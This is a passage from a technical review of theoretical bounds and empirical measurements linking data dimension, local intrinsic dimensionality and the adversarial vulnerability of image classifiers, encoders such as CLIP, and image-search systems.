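The number of pixels does not appear in the bound. If the generator is smooth and locally invertible, ℓ equals m at every image it produces, so the required perturbation shrinks as the dimension of the data grows. Because the theorem also covers any classifier, it comes closest in this group to the 2016 conjecture. But the perturbation shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, more slowly than the 1/ℓ of the LID theorem, and it is measured as a fraction of the image's length instead of the distance to a neighbour.

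The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the generator is smooth. A continuous generator cannot leave an empty gap between two classes, because any path from a latent vector that gives a cat to one that gives a dog yields a continuous series of images. Fawzi and colleagues allow for jumps in their general theorem, which weakens the bound for small perturbations. They also argue that if small perturbations cannot fool human vision, then no smooth generator with very many latent coordinates can describe natural images.

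"Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier" tests its bound on CIFAR-10 with a generator that has 100 latent coordinates. According to the theorem, a perturbation of at most 10% of an image's length is enough to fool any classifier on at least a quarter of the images. In the experiment, a perturbation of 0.02% was enough to fool an ordinary residual network on a quarter of the images, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. The bound is 50 to 500 times larger than these perturbations, so the theorem explains very little of the networks' vulnerability.

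The bound applies even if the attacker may use only images that the generator can produce. An attacker who may use any image could in principle fool the classifier with much smaller perturbations, but a simple change to the classifier limits this advantage. The modified classifier replaces each input with the closest image that the generator can produce and classifies that image. Fawzi and colleagues prove that an attacker who may use any image must then move the input at least half as far as one restricted to generated images.

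### The highest density of a class

Shafahi and colleagues drop the generator and consider images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest value that the probability density of a class reaches, and suppose the classifier gives that class at most half of the cube. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of an input with a different label, with probability at least

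$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(They print 2π in the exponent of their final formula, but their own isoperimetric inequality gives π, the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use.)

In the proof, the inputs that receive other labels fill at least half of the cube, so the volume more than ε away from them is at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$. Only images in that volume are safe from a perturbation of length ε, and the probability that an image from the class falls there is at most U times the volume. If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U = 1, and a perturbation of length 1 succeeds with probability at least 99.3%. When d = 3,072, a length of 1 is less than a twentieth of the typical distance between two random points.

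U is rarely close to 1. If a class still fills its region evenly but each pixel takes values in only half of the range, the region has a volume of $2^{-3072}$ and U is $2^{3072}$. The bound then stays below zero until ε reaches about 26, while two random images of that class are only about 11 apart. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at the typical distance between two images of the class, even though the class varies freely in all 3,072 directions.

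If the images lie on a lower-dimensional sheet, their density in the cube is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues propose first adding slight random noise to every pixel, which gives the sheet some thickness. The theorem then applies, but with noise of up to 8/255 per pixel and about 3,040 directions that leave the sheet, its bound is above zero only once ε reaches roughly 52, close to the cube's longest diagonal of 55.

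A bound too weak to rule out a robust classifier does not show that one exists. Shafahi and colleagues used U to separate the effects of the data from those of training. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the perturbation size at which every classifier becomes vulnerable grows in exact proportion to the distances between images. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, but ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the ordinary networks' extra vulnerability comes from weak training and not from a limit in the data.

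Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to a lower U, since photographs vary in more ways than digits and seem to lie near surfaces of higher dimension. The result is consistent with the LID conjecture, because the maximum-likelihood estimate of LID is higher for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. However, the comparison covers only two data sets, which differ in many other ways.

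### When a robust classifier exists

Pal and colleagues ask what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1, and call a class "concentrated" if nearly all of its probability lies in a set of very small volume. This is almost the opposite of concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the same property "localized", which is clearer.

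The necessary condition is as follows. Suppose some classifier errs on at most a share β of the inputs when an attacker may move each one by up to ε. Then for at least one class there is a set S that holds at least 1 − β of the class's probability and has a volume of at most

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C\,e^{-d\varepsilon},$$

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label. If all K classes are equally common, the same holds for every class with Kβ in place of β, and with C as the largest of these volumes.

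The proof starts from the inputs that are safe from attack, which must lie more than ε inside the region with the correct label. In high dimension, this interior is a tiny fraction of the region's volume. Removing an outer layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about one part in $10^{140}$ of its volume. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem extends this to regions of any shape. A robust classifier therefore exists only if the data are confined to a tiny fraction of the space.

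Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes may occupy the same small set. The sufficient condition therefore adds separation. Each class k must have a set $S_k$ that holds at least 1 − β of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier then exists whose error rate under attacks of size ε is at most β + γ. It gives label k to every input within ε of $S_k$, except inputs that are also within ε of another class's set. Adversarial pruning enforces the same separation for nearest-neighbour classifiers, with r in place of ε. The sufficient condition needs no separate limit on volume, because the necessary condition already implies that classes separated in this way occupy little volume.

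Pal and colleagues give an example of a robust classifier on a sphere of radius 1. Half of the data belong to class 1, whose distance from a fixed pole is evenly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 is unbounded at the pole, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the sphere gives no information. A flat cut through the sphere at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the classes. In high dimension, almost all of class 2 lies close to the equator, far from the cut. An attack of size 0.01 therefore succeeds only against the tenth of class 1 nearest to the cut, about 5% of all inputs.

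Pal and colleagues' example bears directly on the 2016 conjecture, although they do not discuss LID. Away from the pole and the cut, the density changes smoothly, so ℓ is d − 1 at almost every data point. As d grows, LID rises without limit, while the perturbation needed to fool the flat cut on class 1 continues to average 0.05. A higher ℓ still makes it easier to reorder a point's neighbours, but nearly all of those neighbours have the same label. The conjecture therefore cannot hold for every classifier and every continuous distribution, and needs a further condition that keeps the classes from separating.

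These results concern whether a robust classifier exists, and in general they do not show how to find one. But Pal and colleagues construct one for data near several low-dimensional flat subspaces. Their classifier expresses an input as a combination of a few training points and takes a vote among their labels. The inputs that provably keep the same label form a polyhedron around the original, so some long perturbations do not change the label. Pal and colleagues give as a limitation that real images need not lie near flat subspaces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) found that image classes become more localised as resolution rises, although attacks on trained networks become easier.

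### The gap between data and ambient dimension

If robust classifiers may exist for images, the vulnerability may come from what networks learn. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues made an early argument of this kind in *Adversarial vulnerability of neural networks increases with input dimension* (2018). As Shafahi and colleagues summarise it, the output of an untrained network with random weights becomes more sensitive to its input as the number of input coordinates grows. A small perturbation changes the output by roughly its size times the size of the gradient. If each of $d$ coordinates has a gradient of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, changing every coordinate by the same amount, with signs chosen to match the gradient, changes the output in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Going from the 784 pixels of MNIST to the 3,072 values of CIFAR-10 would roughly double the effect.

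Haldar and colleagues study trained two-layer networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Their data form k clusters. Each point has a signal with m coordinates, and a distance-preserving map places this signal in a space with d coordinates. The gap between the two dimensions is g = d − m. Each cluster also has its own random shift in all d coordinates, with variance τ² per coordinate, and each point has a little noise.

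The off-surface weakness comes from the training data. Under standard conditions, long training drives the weights of such a network towards a combination of the training points. Each weight vector therefore has a part that points off the surface, which comes mainly from the cluster shifts. This part adds almost the same amount to a unit's input for every point in a cluster, so it acts like a constant and does no harm on normal data. But an attacker can change the output directly by moving an input in the direction of this part.

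Haldar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an off-surface perturbation of Euclidean length at most of order

$$\frac{m}{c\sqrt{k\,g\,\tau^2}}$$

changes the label, where c is the share of clusters in the rarer class. If the attacker may change each coordinate by a limited amount, the required limit tends to zero as the gap grows. The Euclidean length instead levels off, because the variance τ² has to shrink at least in proportion to m/d.

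The theorem's assumptions are strong. Haldar and colleagues call the condition on the shifts mild, but with two clusters its constants require gτ² to exceed about 2,900. The theorem also assumes that dτ² is small compared with m, so m must be at least in the thousands, far above any of the estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Their experiments nevertheless agree with the trend at lower dimension. Trained networks became easier to fool as d grew with m fixed at 100, and harder to fool as m grew with d fixed at 2,000. Adding a grey border to MNIST digits also made networks easier to fool, although the border leaves every distance between images unchanged and so cannot change LID.

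In the second of these simulations, raising m narrowed the gap but also raised LID, so the two theorems give opposite predictions. The table compares these predictions for d = 3,072, using the journal threshold for bringing the hundredth neighbour into first place and assuming that τ² is proportional to m/d.

| | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance to the neighbour that the attacker must cover | 0.37 | 0.05 |
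| Length of the off-surface perturbation, with m = 10 set to 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| The same, as a share of the signal's length | 1 | 1.02 |

The last row shows that much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of units. In the model of Haldar and colleagues, cluster centres lie at distance $\sqrt{m}$ from the origin, so higher-dimensional data are also more spread out. Under this choice of τ², the bound on the perturbation grows almost exactly in proportion to that distance. If τ² is instead proportional to 1/d, as in one version of their simulations, the formula gives an increase relative to that distance too, but the shifts are then too small to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

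The remaining difference comes from the direction of the move and the type of classifier. The LID theorem describes a query moving towards a stored point, which stays within the sheet if the data lie on a flat one. Haldar and colleagues describe a move off the sheet. This move does not change the order of a 1-NN classifier's neighbours, but a network has weights in those directions, so its output can change. The network's vulnerability off the sheet may therefore fall as m rises, while points on the sheet become easier to reorder.

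Haldar and colleagues also bound the perturbation along the surface, and this bound hardly depends on m when expressed as a fraction of the signal's length. Their clusters are far apart relative to their width, so most of a point's near neighbours belong to its own cluster and share its label. A higher LID makes those neighbours easier to reorder but does not bring the other class closer.

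## Reaching a deep network's features by changing its input

The LID theorems assume that the attacker can move a feature vector directly, but someone attacking a deep network can change only the input, from which the network computes the features. Amsaleg and colleagues address this step in one sentence of their 2016 report, citing other researchers' experiments as evidence that an attacker can alter an image to produce chosen features. Furon separates two weaknesses of systems that search deep features. A small change to an image can shift its features a long way, and a small shift in the features can change the nearest neighbours. LID concerns only the second weakness.

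### How much the input has to change

Write φ for the map from inputs to feature vectors. Its Lipschitz constant C is the most that φ stretches any distance, so for any two inputs a and b

$$\lVert \varphi(a)-\varphi(b)\rVert \le C\,\lVert a-b\rVert.$$

To shift the features by a length D, the attacker must therefore change the input by at least D/C. Furon gives the bound as Δ/C, which mixes units, because Δ is a fraction of a distance. If the query and the target are X apart in feature space, a relative perturbation of δ is a displacement of δX, and the bound becomes

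$$\text{input change} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta X}{C}.$$

Doubling every feature value doubles both X and C and leaves this bound unchanged, as it should. Furon's version would halve.

The bound helps the defender because it limits how small a successful change can be, but it does not show that a small one exists. C is the most the network stretches distances anywhere in the input space, and the network may stretch them far less near a given image or in the direction the attacker needs. Proving that a network is vulnerable requires an upper limit on the size of the smallest successful change.

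For very small changes to an input, a smooth network behaves like a matrix J of partial derivatives, so an input change r shifts the features by Jr. If J can produce every feature displacement, the shortest input change that produces a displacement of length D has a length between D/σ_max and D/σ_min, where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of J. The two limits can be far apart. Suppose J stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and shrinks another to a tenth. A displacement of 1 in the stretched direction then requires an input change of length 0.1, while a displacement of 0.5 in the shrunken direction requires one of length 5. The shortest move in feature space therefore need not correspond to the smallest change to the input, as Furon points out.

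The table compares two invented networks. Both map two images 20 units apart to feature vectors 10 units apart, and in both the attacker wants to make the hundredth neighbour the nearest. The values of δ come from the journal threshold.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| LID of the features | 5 | 50 |
| Relative perturbation δ | 0.60 | 0.088 |
| Feature displacement | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| Stretch in the direction the attacker needs | 100 | 0.5 |
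| Input change | 0.06 | 1.76 |

Network A has the lower LID but is about 30 times easier to attack. If network B stretches no distance by a factor of more than 0.5, producing the displacement requires an input change of at least 1.76. This is just over 1.74, the largest Euclidean length that a limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows on a CIFAR-10 image.

Stretching all distances equally makes a network neither easier nor harder to attack, because the displacement grows by the same factor. A network is easy to attack if it stretches the attacker's perturbation much more than it stretches the differences between natural images. The ratio of these two stretches is 200 for network A and 1 for network B, and it cannot be inferred from LID.

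### Whether any input has the wanted features

Furon also warns that there may be no image with the wanted features, because φ may not be a surjection, meaning that it may not reach every point of its output space. The proofs put the moved point on the straight line between two feature vectors, and the network may not map any input to that point. For example, a network with one input x and two features, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), maps the inputs 1 and −1 to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every point between these has two positive features, but at least one feature is zero for any x. An attacker who starts at (1, 0) can get closer to (0, 1) by shrinking the first feature, but can reach it only by going through (0, 0).

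Caffenet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, has 154,587 input values and 186,624 values in its second convolutional layer. When a layer in this kind of network has more dimensions than the input, its outputs fill none of the volume of its space, so almost no vector in that space has a matching image. This obstacle does not apply to the last hidden layer, which has only 4,096 values.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, examine which building blocks of networks reach every output. They prove that plain two-layer networks with ReLU units do not do so for almost all weights, and neither does the standard attention layer used in transformers. However, any continuous function f becomes surjective inside the usual transformer block, which computes

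$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x.$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Its output is bounded, so f(LN(x)) never exceeds some length M. To get the output y, one needs an x equal to y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side always lies within M of y, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point in place. That point is the required x. (The argument needs LN to be continuous, which the small constant that software adds to its denominator ensures.)

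These results leave the question open for images. Most of them concern blocks with equal input and output dimensions, and x may be any vector, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. A continuous network maps this bounded set of images to a bounded set of features, so some feature vectors cannot be reached from any image. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that a suitable input may exist but be too hard to find. It may also be far from the original image.

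But an attacker rarely needs one exact feature vector, because any image whose features rank the target first is enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether such images exist close to ordinary photographs.

### Copying the features of another photograph

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a source photograph to bring its features in a chosen layer as close as possible to those of an unrelated "guide" photograph. They changed no colour value by more than a fixed amount, usually 10 out of 255, and the altered picture still looked like the source.

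The table gives the feature distance remaining between the altered source and the guide, as a share of the original distance. The last row is for an untrained network with random weights.

| Limit on each colour value (out of 255) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffenet, second convolutional layer | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Caffenet, last hidden layer | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
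| Random weights, last hidden layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

In the last hidden layer, a limit of 10 let the attacker cover about 88% of the distance to an unrelated photograph. An input change within this limit has a length of at most 15.4, while two photographs are about 118 apart if they differ by 0.3 of the brightness range at a typical colour value. On that assumption, the network stretches the perturbation more than six times as much as it stretches the difference between the photographs.

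These displacements are far larger than most changes of rank require. Even at ℓ = 5, moving 60% of the way to the hundredth neighbour is enough to make it the nearest. In this network, LID can affect how small a successful perturbation might be, but at a limit of 10 it probably does not determine whether the attack succeeds. The untrained network was also easy to manipulate, and Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be the cause.

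In 71 of 100 random pairs, the altered image and the guide also had exactly the same three nearest neighbours in Caffenet's last hidden layer, and in 95 they shared at least two. Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label.

The linear approximation given by J is inaccurate for changes of this size. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the resulting images stayed at least 80% as far from the guide as the source was. Even with the full network, they sometimes had to loosen the limit for handwritten digits and low-resolution images until traces of the guide became visible. In a version of Caffenet retrained to recognise photographic styles, the search often stopped far from the guide's features.

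Hand-designed features can be manipulated in the same way. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites earlier work by Tatu and colleagues, who used adversarial noise to give any two images nearly identical SIFT features.

### Attacks on image and text search

*Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) applied feature matching to image search. The search system turns each picture into a descriptor, a feature vector of length 1, and ranks stored pictures by the inner product of their descriptors with the query's. A point partway along the straight line between two different descriptors has length less than 1, so no picture can have it as its descriptor. An attacker can instead aim for that point scaled to length 1, which gives the same ranking.

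They altered a picture of a flower to minimise the sum of the mismatch between its descriptor and the hidden target picture's, and the distortion of the flower. The table gives averages over 70 queries about Paris landmarks as the weight on the distortion increases. The typical changes and the distances are calculated from their averages.

| Weight on distortion | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
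| Typical change per colour value (out of 255) | 34 | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| Cosine similarity to the target's descriptor | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.956 | 0.767 |
| Distance to the target's descriptor | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

A close match required a much larger change than the limit of 10 that Sabour and colleagues used. Tolias and colleagues wanted to hide the target's content, so the change itself could be visible.

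When they knew every component of the system, the altered flower retrieved the right pictures as well as the target itself did. Mean average precision, a score for how high the relevant pictures rank, stayed at 41.3 out of 100. The attack worked much less well without that knowledge. When they optimised flowers against two networks at once and then submitted them to a third, the score on the Paris queries fell from 54.0 to 6.6. Sabour and colleagues similarly found that other networks misclassified 54% of their altered images, but usually not as the guide's class. The directions that a network stretches most thus differ partly from those of other networks, and an attacker who knows only the LID of the features still lacks the most important information, which is what those directions are.

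An attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes to text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tests CLIP, a pair of networks that give an image and its caption similar feature vectors, on searching photographs with written queries. The attacker changes one or two characters of the query to move its vector towards that of an unrelated sentence. The search then returned fewer of the right photographs, and an ordinary CLIP model returned irrelevant ones. The bound D/C still holds if one defines a distance between sentences, but the attacker can choose only from a finite list of edits.

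### Nearly blank images

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, tested two more recent kinds of image encoder, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv3 (which learns from images alone). They started with a white canvas and repeatedly changed one colour value at random, keeping each change that raised the cosine similarity between the encoder's output for the canvas and a chosen target vector. After 50,000 attempts, the canvas had a few hundred coloured dots and no recognisable content. They then checked whether the target ranked first among 1,000 candidates.

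| | OpenCLIP, class names | OpenCLIP, captions | DINOv3, class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target ranked first | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Share of colour values changed | 0.29% | 0.28% | 0.61% |
| Mean similarity, blank canvas | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Mean similarity, dotted canvas | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Mean similarity, real photographs | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

The features do not have to match the target exactly. With class names as targets, the similarities for OpenCLIP correspond to a distance of about 1.28 before the search and 1.16 after it. This reduction of about 10% was enough to make the target the closest of the 1,000 candidates in most cases. For DINOv3, the distance fell by about a third.

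The experiment is good evidence that images with the wanted features exist, even far from any natural photograph. It is weaker evidence of how little an attacker has to change a real photograph, because every search began from a blank canvas. For OpenCLIP with class names, the 0.29% is about 440 colour values, so the total change has a Euclidean length of at most 21. The 8/255 limit would allow a length of up to 12 for an image of this size.

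Gupta and colleagues also blended the dotted canvases with real photographs of the target. Similarity to the target often dropped sharply partway through the blend and recovered near the photograph. Images with features near a given target can therefore form widely separated groups, and a straight line in pixel space need not be even roughly straight in feature space.

### The output layer and the nearest neighbour

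Even an attacker who can reach any feature vector may not need to change its neighbours. The last layer of an ordinary classifier multiplies the feature vector φ by a weight vector $w_j$ for each class j, adds a constant $b_j$, and returns the class with the highest score. The boundary between two classes is a flat surface, and the distance to it from a feature vector that the network assigns to class y is

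$$\frac{(w_y\cdot\varphi+b_y)-(w_j\cdot\varphi+b_j)}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert}.$$

LID does not appear in this formula.

A network's output layer can be easier or harder to fool than a 1-NN classifier on the same features, depending on where the training examples lie. Suppose the features lie on a line, the output layer's boundary is at 0, and the only training examples are one of class A at 1 and one of class B at −9. A query at 2 changes its output-layer label after moving 2 units, but its 1-NN label changes only after 6 units, when it passes −4. If the examples are at 9 and −1 instead, a query at 5 changes its 1-NN label after 1 unit and its output-layer label after 5.

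Sabour and colleagues found this difference in practice. When they altered images only to change the label, the features in the last hidden layer did not end up close to those of any training image, unlike the features of images altered to match a guide image. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that attacks move the features in the last convolutional layer away from the original class and towards the target class. The two findings are compatible because features can move towards a class without ending up close to any of its members.

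Rearranging the scores shows how the two rules are related. The highest score belongs to the class with the smallest value of

$$\lVert\varphi-w_j\rVert^2-\big(\lVert w_j\rVert^2+2b_j\big).$$

The output layer therefore behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule with one stored vector and one fixed offset per class. If the term in brackets is the same for every class, the offsets cancel and the layer picks the nearest weight vector. In that case, it also agrees with k-NN on the training features if each class's features bunch tightly around a single point and the weight vectors match those points, up to a common shift and scale. Classifiers trained long after they fit every training image tend towards this arrangement, called neural collapse. The boundary then lies halfway between two class centres, so an attacker has to move the features about half the distance between them, whatever the LID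 inside each cluster.

Some defences apply k-NN to deep features instead of relying on the output layer, and, as Furon notes, other researchers have since scrutinised them.

CLIP uses a nearest-neighbour rule directly. It computes a vector for the text of each possible label and returns the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's, which for vectors of length 1 is the nearest one (*ATAC*, 2025). Changing the label means bringing another label's vector into first place, which is the kind of rank change that the LID theorems describe. The attack in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) does this by raising the similarity to the target label and lowering the similarity to the true label, with more weight on the true label until the prediction changes. However, the theorems hold in the limit of ever larger collections, and CLIP searches only one vector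 per label, or 1,000 for the ImageNet classes.

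## Measurements of dimension and robustness in trained networks

If the 2016 conjecture holds for trained networks, images with a higher LID in a network's feature space should need smaller perturbations to be misclassified. Testing this requires measuring each clean image's LID in some layer and the length of the smallest perturbation that causes the network to misclassify it. Researchers have instead measured related quantities, such as the LID of images after an attack, the spread of the inputs a network assigns to one class, and the effect of image resolution.

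### LID after an attack

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) estimated the LID of clean and attacked images in the layers of three convolutional networks, which classify MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, and photographed house numbers from SVHN. For each image, they measured the distances to its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images. They also tested images with random noise of the same size as the attack.

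In the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which outputs the ten class probabilities, attacked images had much higher estimates of local intrinsic dimensionality than clean images, while noisy images had about the same estimates as clean ones. The attacked images stood out only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, not in the pixels or the convolutional layers. Ma and colleagues rescaled the plotted estimates to run from 0 to 1, so the plot shows which are higher but not their actual values.

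They explain the difference by proposing that the attack moves the image away from the sheet its class lies near. Its neighbours then come from several sheets, which together span more directions than any one sheet.

This result does not test the 2016 theorem, which uses the LID at a point's starting position to predict how far the point has to move. Ma and colleagues instead compare the LID before and after the move. Attacked images could have a higher LID than clean ones even if every clean image had the same LID.

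A simple case shows how much a move off the sheet raises the estimate. Suppose clean data evenly fill a flat sheet of dimension m, and an attack lifts a point to a height h above it. A clean point at distance ρ along the sheet is then at distance r from the attacked point, where r² = h² + ρ². The probability within distance r is proportional to $(r^2-h^2)^{m/2}$, and the definition of ID_F gives

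$$\mathrm{ID}_F(r) = \frac{m\,r^2}{r^2-h^2} = m\left(1+\frac{h^2}{\rho^2}\right).$$

The apparent dimension rises by 1% if h is a tenth of ρ, and doubles if h equals ρ. Random noise has the same effect, because in a high-dimensional space it is almost entirely perpendicular to the sheet. Small attacks should therefore leave the estimate nearly unchanged in pixel space, as Ma and colleagues found. In the deep layers, an attack moves the features much farther than noise of the same size does, so the estimate rises only for the attacked image.

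In the formula, the apparent dimension also grows without limit as r shrinks towards h. Ma and colleagues take the theoretical LID of an attacked image to be the dimension of the surrounding region of similarly misclassified inputs. But they estimate LID from distances to clean data, which carry no information about the region's dimension.

In the last layer, low confidence alone may produce a large difference between the LID estimates of clean and adversarial images. Suppose the batch has ten images of each class. A clean image with a probability close to 1 for its class has almost the same output as the other nine images of that class. If those nine lie at a distance of 0.01, and the other 11 of its 20 nearest neighbours at 1.41, the LID estimate is about 0.45. If an attack stops just past the decision boundary, it might leave the image with a probability of 0.55 for one class and 0.45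 for another. The 20 clean images of these two classes are then 0.64 or 0.78 away, and the estimate is about 10.

The estimate rises more than twentyfold because the network is unsure, regardless of the dimension of the region around the image. Low confidence is probably not the only cause, since the estimates also helped to identify images from an attack that continues well past the decision boundary. Ma and colleagues detected these images with a classifier trained on the estimates from all layers.

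Weerasinghe and colleagues set out to explain why attacks raise LID. They consider a clean point, the position to which an attack moves it, and a clean reference point. Let s be the length of the move, y the distance from the new position to the reference point, and F the distance distribution around the new position. Their theorem places the LID at the new position between two bounds, which lie close to either side of

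$$\frac{\ln\big(F(y)/F(s)\big)}{\ln(y/s)}.$$

This is the two-ball formula with radii s and y. Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that LID rises with the size of the move, but the formula alone does not imply this. Where the local power law holds, F(y)/F(s) equals $(y/s)^{\ell}$, so the formula gives ℓ for every s. Their theorem also relies on the continuity conditions of the 2016 theorem, which fail if the attack moves the point off the sheet.

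The evidence for a rise in LID comes from an experiment on 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each image was moved in the direction that increases a classifier's training error, by up to 2.5 times its original distance to a reference image. The LID estimate and both bounds rose with the size of the move.

In the flat-sheet formula, a height of 2.5 times ρ multiplies the apparent dimension by about 7, but most attacks on classifiers are much smaller. If the reference image is 10 units away, the 8/255 limit on a CIFAR-10 image allows a move of at most 0.17 times that distance, which raises the apparent dimension by at most about 3%.

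Weerasinghe and colleagues also found that the attack moved an image closer to its reference image in only 5.6% of cases on MNIST and 0.65% on CIFAR-10. In the LID theorem, by contrast, the query moves straight towards a stored point. The reference images were ordinary neighbours, not the attacker's targets, so these figures don't measure how often an attack approaches another class.

The theorem and this experiment also link LID to perturbation size in opposite ways. According to the theorem, a high LID before the attack means that a small perturbation is enough, whereas in the experiment a large perturbation causes a high LID after the attack. The LID of attacked images is therefore not evidence for the theorem.

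### The spread of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues compared the effective dimension of each network's class regions with the network's robustness. They computed the covariance matrix of the sampled inputs, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The effective dimension is the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals the number of coordinates if the samples vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. They also estimated the dimension from the ratio of the distances to each sample's two nearest neighbours. For high-dimensional regions this estimate is only a lower bound, because the number of samples needed for an accurate one grows exponentially with the dimension.

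| | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region of a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 (lower bound) |

The standard network labelled 94.8% of clean test images correctly and had a robust accuracy of zero. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of the training methods explicitly aimed to reduce the ratio. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend among ImageNet networks.

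The images that CLIP matches closely with a given text form a region of its input space. When these regions were sampled, the one for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", roughly nine-tenths of the 150,528 input dimensions.

Strictly speaking, every class region of these CIFAR-10 networks has all 3,072 dimensions. A network's class probability is a continuous function of the input, so if it exceeds 90% at one image, it also exceeds 90% at every image close enough to it, in every direction. A participation ratio of 250 describes the shape of the sampled points, which vary a lot in some directions and little in the rest. For example, if 250 directions have a variance of 1 and the other 2,822 have a variance of 0.01, the participation ratio is about 309, although the points vary in all 3,072 dimensions.

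The figure for the standard network depends heavily on the sampling method, which adjusts random noise until the network is 90% confident. If a network is so easy to fool that the noise hardly has to change, the samples are still nearly pure noise. A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of

$$\frac{3{,}072}{1+3{,}072/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 3{,}063,$$

which is almost exactly the standard network's value. For a standard ImageNet network, Salvatore and colleagues report a ratio of over 130,000, and a million samples of noise would give about 130,800.

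Their other results for standard networks agree with this. The samples look like noise and end up close to where they started, so the figure of 3,060 mostly shows that tiny changes to random noise are enough to get a confident label. This is a form of adversarial vulnerability, and therefore cannot independently explain that vulnerability.

The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation with robustness. A robust network responds less to each small change, so the starting noise has to change more before the network is confident, and the samples lose more of their original spread. In the regions of lowest dimension, the average squared distance between the samples and their starting noise was about 600, compared with 512 between two random images.

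The 90% threshold probably adds to this effect by increasing the distance the noise has to travel to reach a robust network's region. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give 95% or more. Typical photographs of a class therefore lie inside the standard network's region but outside the robust network's.

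Still, the results for robust networks reflect more than the sampling method. In the network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and samples from them looked recognisably like those animals. In a network with 60% robust accuracy, the dog and horse regions had ratios of 307 and 289, and people could recognise the animals in the samples. Because the samples began as noise, they must have picked up some of the structure that people use to identify these animals.

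However, dimension and robustness do not match closely. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio of its class regions ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog region was almost as spread out as pure noise, and none of the samples were recognisable.

The 18 networks also differ in architecture, training data and training method, any of which could affect both quantities. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that lowering the dimension of class regions is necessary for robustness. Testing this would require training networks that differ only in a penalty on the dimension and measuring whether their robust accuracy changes.

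They support the suggestion with a simplified model, in which the class region is a flat ellipsoid of dimension d at a random position in the cube of all D-dimensional images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, and each of these adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The other term is the part of the distance that lies within the ellipsoid's own directions, when the random image is beyond its edge.

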